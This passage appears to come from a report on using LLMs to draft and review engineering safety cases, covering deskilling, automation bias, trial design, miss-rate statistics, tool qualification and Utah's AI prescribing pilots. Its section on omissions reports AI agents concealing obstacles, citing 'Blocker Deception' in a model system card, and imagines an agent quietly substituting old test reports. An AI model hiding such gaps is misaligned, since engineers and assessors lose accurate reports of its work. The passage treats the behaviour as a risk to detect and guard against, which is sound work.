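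A fall of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. When the review appeared, its authors had found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

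| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Given the uncertainty in the Norwegian figures, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The AI was also gone by the final phase in Norway, but it was still in routine use in Poland. Doctors who expect to have the AI back for the next patient may concentrate less. Their results would then look like lost skill, but might recover as soon as they had to work alone. The studies give reason to worry about deskilling,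 but they don't establish that it happens.

A loss of skill would be even harder to detect in safety engineering. A doctor may do hundreds of colonoscopies a year, and the hospital can count the growths found. A modeller may spend most of a year on one safety case, and nobody can count the hazards they failed to think of.

New engineers are a separate problem because they have not yet developed the skill. If models write all the drafts, a graduate may start out reviewing arguments without ever having tried to build one and seen it fail. The British nuclear industry has so many recruits to train that it will soon have to decide how much of a safety case recruits should write themselves. A company could have each trainee write part of a real case before seeing the AI's version. This would take some time, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that such practice is needed most where the automation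 is best, because people get the least practice there.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A reviewer can check a false statement, such as the wrong leak rate in the Idaho draft, against its source, but when a draft leaves out a cause of over-radiation, the reviewer has no statement to check.

A finished draft also draws the reviewer's attention to the branches it contains. To notice a missing branch in the X-ray case, the reviewer has to stop reading and ask what else could give a passenger too much radiation, which repeats part of the hazard analysis. Few people do this without a specific reason, especially when the draft is well written and the deadline is close.

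*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an older experiment that shows how this can happen. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right about when they needed to act. On a few occasions, the aid failed to alert them to an event that the gauges clearly showed. In those cases, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Both groups could see the gauges, but the students with the aid had apparently come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

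An experienced assessor does notice some omissions, because they can check the draft against a mental list of what it should contain. Anyone who knows reactors will notice if the draft leaves out the shutdown system, which every reactor needs. The tape on the X-ray interlock isn't on any such list, so experience with other scanners helps only if it prompts the assessor to visit this scanner.

AI agents can also leave out what went wrong while they were working. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

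Suppose an agent writing the X-ray case can't open the interlock tests for the new software, so it uses the old tests and doesn't mention the problem. Goal G3 now cites a real test report, and the reference works, so a reviewer has little reason to ask whether a newer report exists. An engineer in the same position could also hide the problem, but would know about it and could answer if the assessor asked.

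OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The agent in the wildfire-monitor study had a similar instruction to state any gaps. But a company doesn't have to rely on the model's own account, because an ordinary program can record every file that the agent tried and failed to open, and attach the list to the draft. This is easy to do and would catch the missing tests, though not a document that the agent never looked for.

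### Three ways to organise the work

A company can have the AI draft the argument and an engineer check it, have the engineer write first and use the AI to raise objections, or have the two work separately and then compare their results.

Simple arithmetic shows where the choice matters. Take one cause of over-radiation, and let a be the chance that the AI thinks of it, w the chance that an engineer thinks of it when starting from a blank page, and r the chance that an engineer notices its absence from a finished draft. If the AI drafts, the chance that the cause ends up in the safety case is

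a + (1 − a) × r

If the engineer writes first and the AI then looks for what is missing, it is

w + (1 − w) × a

Working separately gives the same chance as letting the engineer go first, provided the engineer's draft doesn't influence the AI. Suppose w is 60 percent and r is 30 percent. These numbers and the values of a in the table are invented.

| | Cause is in the files (a = 90%) | Cause is undocumented (a = 20%) |
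|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer checks | 93% | 44% |
| Engineer writes, AI objects | 96% | 68% |
| Both work separately, then compare | 96% | 68% |

Whether the engineers or the AI go first hardly matters for documented causes, so a company may as well choose the cheapest order. It matters a lot for undocumented causes if engineers are less likely to notice a missing cause in review than to think of it from scratch (r < w). If the two are equally likely, nothing is lost by letting the AI go first.

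In both the flight simulation and the trial with planted errors, people did worse when a machine had gone first and was wrong, which suggests that r is lower. But a more direct test of who goes first found no clear difference. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. The clinician and an AI each gave an independent assessment, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be chance. Without AI they averaged 75 percent.

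This is good evidence for comparing two independent opinions and against a strong preference about who goes first. But the written cases contained all the relevant facts, so they resemble the first column of the table more than the second. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which leaves little room for a clinician to add anything it missed.

In safety engineering, the evidence comes mainly from the practitioners in Viger's project, who found generated objections most valuable after making their own first pass. No similar study has compared the three arrangements on the same safety case. The nuclear trials, in which the AI wrote first, mostly measured how much time it saved.

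On balance, the evidence favours having the engineer list the hazards, their causes and the main claims before seeing anything from the AI. The AI can make its own list separately, and the engineer can then compare the two. After that, it matters much less who writes the text linking each claim to its evidence, because a reviewer can check those links against the documents. The evidence for this approach comes largely from medicine and flight simulation, and a good trial with safety engineers could overturn the conclusion.

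Working separately adds little work if it covers only the list of causes. For the X-ray scanner, that might take an engineer a morning and a conversation with a technician. Having both write the entire case would roughly double the drafting, and most of the differences between the two versions would be in wording.

An engineer may find an AI's draft easier to follow in small steps than as a finished document. Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024), in *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign*, argue that people must understand an AI's suggestions and take responsibility for them. Their agent uses a model of the system's components to work through a safety analysis in very small decisions. They demonstrate it on a simplified automated driving system but do not test whether engineers understand the result better.

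Graydon and Lehman suggest a cheaper alternative that few researchers have considered. If an LLM is useful because it has absorbed common patterns of argument and objection, a company could give its engineers those patterns directly, as templates and checklists. One line on such a list might be "Ask the maintenance staff how they get round the interlock." If the only comparison group in an experiment had no templates or checklists, the LLM would look better than it should.

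## What evidence would justify less human review?

A company that wants its engineers to check less of an AI's work needs evidence that safety won't suffer. In May 2025 Graydon and Lehman looked for such evidence and found 14 works on LLMs and assurance arguments: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using a model to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language (some proposed more than one use). Only eight studied whether the method worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it did.

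### What the eight studies measured

Researchers in four of the works quizzed a model about notation, as the Toronto team did with its 19 questions. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals anyone can find online. They also think the score should not be treated as a measure of competence. A student can memorise the rule that a goal may have several sub-goals and still not notice that the X-ray scanner's list of causes is incomplete.

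In six works, researchers asked a model to reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people had written. The published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model could have been repeating what it had seen. The examples were also small, and they left out most of what an aircraft manufacturer must do to meet the separate standards for system development, safety assessment, software and electronic hardware. This type of test also assumes that the human version is the right one to copy. When some researchers reported that a model hadn't produced the "right number" of defeaters, Graydon and Lehman asked what the right number would be.

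Other researchers compared several models or prompts, usually by scoring them against a human-made example. These comparisons can help a team choose a model, but the best model tested may still not be good enough.

None of the eight studies measured the effect on certification. A company would use the model alongside engineers, managers and assessors, and Graydon and Lehman argue that what matters is how well the people and the model perform together.

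They also describe LLM output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning text produced without regard for whether it is true. They therefore expect LLMs to struggle with unusual cases and to repeat faults in their training data. A company can't tell from the label how often the output is wrong, but researchers can test both predictions.

### Fourteen open questions

Graydon and Lehman went through the safety process step by step and listed 14 questions about what an LLM might change. The questions fall into four groups.

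| Group | What the questions concern | Closest evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Its design; oversight of the design | None |
| The evidence | Quality of citations; noticing when a system's quirks call for different evidence; noticing counterevidence; seeking more evidence when necessary | Ikhwantri and colleagues counted links to sources, but not whether the sources supported the claims |
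| The written argument | Readability of the argument and of its text; familiarity to readers; best practice; depth; noticing counterarguments | Yu and colleagues rated LLM reviews, and practitioners in Viger's project used generated defeaters |
| The outcome | Assessment of the argument; total cost of certification | Nuclear analysts estimated the time saved on a first draft |

Recent studies answer some of the objections. Odu and colleagues wrote their own reference case for Baidu Apollo, so GPT-4o couldn't have memorised it, but its prompt contained much of their work. Ikhwantri and colleagues used a real company's documents, but had no human-written cases for comparison.

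Some tests use assurance cases larger than toy examples. The two in Viger's project have 317 and 506 elements, according to Rohlinger and colleagues. However, the researchers asked a model for objections to arguments that people had written, so their work doesn't show that a model could write an argument of that size.

Nobody seems to have answered the questions about system design or measured the total cost of certification. An LLM could make the design worse and raise the total cost without anyone noticing a fault in the document. For example, the engineers who write the X-ray scanner's safety case may usually persuade the designers to add a second timer. If a model writes the case instead, the scanner may end up with only one timer, and the document may describe it accurately.

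Supporters of automation could fairly reply that human review has never passed a rigorous trial. The two experts who read the European aviation case both noticed only 4 of its 29 faults. A good trial would therefore have to test the human reviewers as well as the AI.

### A trial that would help

Researchers could plant faults in realistic safety cases that no model has seen in training. Experts would agree beforehand on how serious each fault is, from a duplicate label to a missing hazard that could kill someone. Because the researchers would know which faults were there to find, they would avoid a problem in Viger's project, where reviewers often disagreed about whether an objection was any good.

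The researchers would assign teams at random to work in one of three ways, and a fourth arm would have no people:

- engineers alone
- engineers with checklists and argument patterns
- engineers with an AI
- an AI alone

The second arm tests Graydon and Lehman's cheaper alternative to an LLM.

Some of the missing hazards should also be absent from the documents. A person playing the technician would know about the tape on the interlock but would mention it only if asked about maintenance. Every arm of the study could question the technician, and the AI working alone could do so in writing.

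The researchers would count the serious faults each arm missed, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. They would also test how well each team understood the system afterwards. A few weeks later, they might tell the engineers that the supplier had changed the interlock's timer and ask which claims no longer held. A team that found every planted fault but couldn't answer that question would be poorly prepared to run the scanner.

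A trial like this could be fairly small. Suppose engineers alone find 60 percent of the serious faults and engineers with an AI find 75 percent. If each result were independent, the standard formula gives about 150 faults per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. But results from the same team are correlated, because a good team will find more faults of every kind. With ten faults per case and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each team, each arm would need about 285 faults, or 29 teams. The three arms with people would need 87 teams. A single company could not easily supply that many, but an industry or a regulator could organise the trial.

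The trial would still have weaknesses. Researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and engineers who know they are in a trial will probably look harder than they would in their normal work. Including some sound cases would help, since a team that expects a certain number of faults in every document will keep looking until it finds that many. The researchers could also use old safety cases for systems whose faults came to light later, but accounts of the famous ones, such as the Nimrod, are probably in a model's training data. To keep the test useful for later models, the researchers would have to keep the cases private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the work.

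In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) list ways to evaluate LLMs for nuclear use, including a comparative study with human participants and a long-term assessment of the effect on the organisation. They don't specify how to run either, leaving the choice of methods to future guidance. They warn that no amount of evaluation can make up for a poorly understood workflow, which is a good reason to watch how assessors actually work before designing the trial.

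### Why a clean record proves little

A trial can show which arrangement finds more faults, but it takes far more data to show that serious misses are very rare. Suppose an AI reviewer has handled n independent cases without missing anything serious. If its true miss rate per case is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

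(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Cases with no serious miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The last two rows are examples from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), which proposes rules for deciding how AI may take part in each piece of engineering work. The last row requires about 3,000 cases without a miss, which would take a company that writes ten safety cases a year about 300 years. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 cases.

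Even these figures are too generous for a reviewer, because most cases may have nothing seriously wrong with them. If one case in 200 has a fatal flaw, a program that approved everything would still have a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. Even 3,000 cases would contain only about 15 fatal flaws, and a reviewer that caught all 15 might still miss up to 18 percent of such flaws in the long run. A company therefore has to measure a reviewer on flawed cases, and planting faults is the only quick way to get enough of them.

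The formula also depends on conditions that safety cases rarely meet. Tan requires a recurring population of similar tasks, a fixed version of the model, and a trusted way to find out which answers were right. A safety case for a new type of reactor does not belong to such a population. Tan rules out statistical guarantees for one-off work and does not accept subjective probabilities as a substitute.

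Tan also requires the AI to decide a minimum share of the cases itself. Otherwise it could achieve a perfect record by referring every case to a person. If it decides only half of them, the company needs about 600 cases to get 299 AI decisions.

How low the miss rate has to be depends on the costs of an accident and of delay.

### What could stand in for numbers

Some tasks are smaller and recur more often. A long safety case may contain thousands of links between claims and documents, so a company could check several hundred within months. But links from one project aren't independent, because one badly labelled folder could make fifty of them wrong. The results would also apply only to links, not to finding missing hazards.

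For some tasks, an exact check can replace a track record. In Tan's main example, an AI wrote a program that produces the three-dimensional design of a section of wing spar, the beam that runs along an aircraft's wing. Ordinary software then measured the design, and the workflow accepted the AI's program because it passed all 23 checks. It didn't matter how often the AI made mistakes, because the workflow would not have accepted a design that failed any check.

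Such checks cover only what someone has written into them. Later in the same study, the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation had converged, meaning that its result no longer changed as the simulation became finer. The rules Tan had fixed beforehand didn't allow a pass, so the question went to an engineer. A company could handle safety cases the same way, with software confirming that the interlock report covers the current version and an engineer deciding whether the tests resemble real use.

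Agreement between repeated runs of the same model is weak evidence for reducing human review. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked an assistant based on GPT-4o three times for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. It answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. These values are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness is only 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. None of the answers mentioned temperature, so an engineer who took their agreement as confirmation could have used a value far too high for hot metal. Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but their mistakes are also correlated.

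A company can also run the AI alongside its normal process for a year or two without letting its output affect any decision. Engineers would write and review cases as usual, then compare their findings with the AI's. This gives realistic evidence at little risk. The comparison won't reveal faults that both the engineers and the AI missed, so the company would still want to plant some.

### How standards decide when to trust a tool

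Safety standards already have a procedure, called tool qualification, for deciding how far engineers may rely on a software tool without checking its output separately. The first step is to assess what an error in the tool could do and whether anyone would catch it.

In civil aviation, a company must qualify a software tool if it relies on the tool's output without full manual verification. The software standard DO-178C refers companies to a companion document, DO-330, for tool qualification. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains the distinction between tools that can put errors into flight software, such as compilers, and tools that can only fail to detect errors, such as automated tests. A tool that writes code for the most critical software has to meet the strictest of five qualification levels, while a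 tool that checks such code normally has to meet only the least strict. The requirement rises by one level if the company uses the checking tool's results to justify dropping other checks.

Under ISO 26262, car engineers first decide whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, they rate their confidence that the error would be prevented or caught. According to a summary by Siemens, which sells engineering software, high confidence gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3. Only tools at TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification. Validas's *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* describes TCL1 as requiring the user to manually verify everything the tool produces.

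IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has three classes of tool. T1 tools, such as text editors, can't affect the final program. T2 tools test or check it, and T3 tools produce something that becomes part of it. Read literally, the standard could put an LLM that drafts safety cases in T1, because the text never becomes code. That would be strange, since the LLM's mistakes could lead an operator to run an unsafe plant. These standards are therefore useful here mainly by analogy.

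Applied that way, the car industry's method gives different levels to the same LLM:

| Use of the LLM | Possible error | Would someone catch it? | Level by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the case, and engineers compare every number with its source | Wrong leak rate | Very probably | TCL1 |
| Drafts the case, and engineers read the finished text | Missing hazard | Doubtful | TCL3 |
| Reviews the case in addition to a full human review | Missed fault | Probably, if people don't check less as a result | TCL1 or TCL2 |
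| Reviews the case instead of people | Missed fault | Probably not before the system is in use | TCL3 |

The tool confidence level (TCL) depends heavily on the human check. A company can't claim TCL1 just because an engineer signs every draft, since automation bias may make that engineer unlikely to notice errors. It would need to plant faults in drafts and show that its reviewers catch them.

Bagnara points out in *The Qualification of Software Tools* that under ISO 26262 the confidence level applies to a tool in a given tool chain, for a given use. So a supplier couldn't truthfully advertise an LLM as qualified for safety cases in general, but a company might be able to qualify it for checking whether references open the right document.

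Qualifying an LLM for anything broader would be hard. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that verifies software, lists what DO-330 requires: a document defining the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for reporting anomalies, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version. An engineer could write the first document for a reference checker in a day. But nobody knows how to define the complete set of correct answers for an LLM that looks for missing hazards, so the verification plan would have nothing definite to test against.

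### When the model changes

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a company reuse a qualified tool without new work only if its version, requirements, operating environment, qualification level and supporting records all stay the same. If the tool changes, the company has to use an impact analysis to determine which parts of the old qualification still count, and show that the old results still apply.

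This rule is awkward for LLMs because suppliers often replace them within months, so a two-year trial might report on a model that nobody could buy any more. Tan is similarly strict and holds that a statistical guarantee doesn't transfer from one version to the next. Boring and colleagues would let a developer run a smaller set of tests after a minor update to an established model. That seems reasonable if the set covers the failures that matter most, but an update that the supplier calls minor may not be minor for safety cases.

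Newer models are usually better, but an old model's results don guarantee a minimum for its successor. In two tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were worse than their predecessor at reporting obstacles. A new model could also become better at spotting circular arguments but worse at disclosing that it couldn't open a test report.

Trial results from an earlier version of the model still have some value. If the new version finds the same planted faults, the company has a reason to think it is not much worse. Repeating the AI-only part of a trial might take an afternoon, while repeating the part with engineers would take months. The part with engineers is more important if people will be using the output, because a more fluent model may find more faults by itself and still make its users less careful.

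Changing the instructions, search settings (as in the Idaho trial) or available documents can matter as much as changing the model. A company that has tested one configuration should keep it fixed and use a supplier that can't update the model without warning.

### Reducing review one task at a time

The evidence needed to justify less human review may be much easier to get for some tasks than for others, so a company can decide separately for each task in the safety case.

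| Task | Evidence that would justify less checking | What people would still check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate labels, broken references and old versions | An ordinary program catches every planted error of these types | That the program ran on the right files |
| Copying numbers and linking claims to documents | People check several hundred links from different projects and find no serious error | Every link that a critical claim depends on, and a random sample of the rest |
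| Suggesting objections | Engineers with the AI find more planted faults than engineers with checklists | Which objections matter |
| Judging whether a hazard is missing | The AI alone misses no more serious omissions than engineers do, including undocumented ones | Everything, until a trial shows this |

Accepting the safety case isn't in the table, because evidence about accuracy can't settle who should have the authority to do it.

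The company could reduce review of each task in stages. At first, the AI would work in parallel with the engineers, and its output would not affect the case. Then engineers would use its output but check all of it. Once the results met a limit set in advance, they would check every critical item and only a sample of the others. A company with three projects a year might reach the final stage for document links fairly soon. It would collect only three hazard lists a year, so that task would stay at full review for much longer.

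Random samples miss errors more often than one might expect. If 8 of 400 links are wrong, a 10 percent sample has a 43 percent chance of missing all of them. That risk may be acceptable for background details about the site, but not for the evidence that the interlock works, so engineers should check every critical link.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a staged reduction of human review for medical prescriptions. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The company's plan has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes.

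| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No figure given | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

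Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla must meet safety targets and get the state's written approval before moving to the next stage. The targets include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement lasts 12 months and doesn't count as an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to avoid legal liability for harm, and it may not change its safety protocol without all parties' written consent.

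If 100 patients had no serious adverse events, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. Even with 500 such patients, the rate could still be as high as about one in 170, which would be alarming for an acne cream. The numbers alone therefore can't justify the third stage. The company also relies on earlier knowledge, describing acne treatment as low risk and "backed by decades of clinical evidence". This argument is sensible, but it depends on what doctors already know about the drugs, and a new reactor has no comparable history.

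An older pilot program in Utah shows that the success rate depends on how success is defined. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, and at least one of them approved in 97 percent of cases.

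Doctronic would have missed Nolla's 95 percent target on the first figure and met it on the second. The second figure could only be higher, because nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician had approved. A company that plans to reduce review should decide how to count disagreements before it sees any results, and preferably have someone else count them. The state has started an independent review of Doctronic's data.

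Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had called for the programme's immediate suspension, complaining that it learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The state didn't suspend the programme, but set up a joint working group with the board. Safety-case assessors and regulators would probably also object if they learned of a reduction in review only after it happened.

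The staged approach transfers poorly to most safety cases. Nolla's prescriptions are similar and take minutes, so the company can collect hundreds of results in a few months, whereas a single safety case may take months to write and concern a plant unlike any other. A bad reaction to a cream usually appears soon, and a physician can stop the treatment, but a hazard missing from a safety case may stay hidden for decades. Reviewing a safety case after the system is in use, as Nolla's physicians do with prescriptions in the second stage, could be too late. Nolla's patients also give informed consent, while people who live near a reactor usually haven't had that choice.

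Utah's written targets and its requirement for approval at every stage would still be worth copying. So would the rule that a physician reviews every escalation and side effect, whether or not it is in the sample. For a safety case, an engineer would similarly examine every incident, every failed document search and every claim that the AI marked as uncertain.

### When to restore full review

Before a company reduces human review and gets used to the savings, it should write down what would end the reduction. One trigger should be a serious fault that got through. After 300 cases without a miss, the miss rate is probably below 1 percent, but a single miss raises that bound to about 1.6 percent, which is too high for a company that set its limit at 1 percent. The miss should count even if an engineer found the fault by luck before anyone got hurt.

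The company should also return to full review whenever it uses a new model, new instructions or a new type of system, until it has repeated its tests. Evidence from airport scanners may not apply to hospital scanners, because hospital staff use different settings and patients come back for more scans.

Poor records can also make it hard to justify less human review. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the hazard-analysis method STPA to AI safety tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include a call to the model that nobody logged, two documents attributed to different model versions without warning, and a report sent out with errors still unresolved. If a company can't tell which version wrote a claim, it can't tell whether its test results apply to that claim.

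The company should watch its reviewers too. If they haven't changed an AI draft for six months, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading them. The company could find out which by planting a few faults in each batch. If engineers who used to find eight out of ten planted faults now find five, the company is getting much less protection than it assumed when it reduced the review.

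Sometimes only part of the argument needs another review. The defeater cards proposed by Gohar and colleagues include a field for monitoring arrangements and the events that should prompt a team to re-evaluate an objection. A team that dismissed an objection about the X-ray interlock could write that any change to the maintenance procedure reopens the objection. Whoever later changed the procedure would then know that someone had to recheck the interlock argument.

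After reduced review misses a serious mistake, the company also has to recheck the cases that passed under it, starting with those in which the same mistake could do the most harm. It needs engineers who still know how to review safety cases, both for this work and for any return to full review. A company should therefore include the cost of keeping those engineers in practice in its estimate of the savings.
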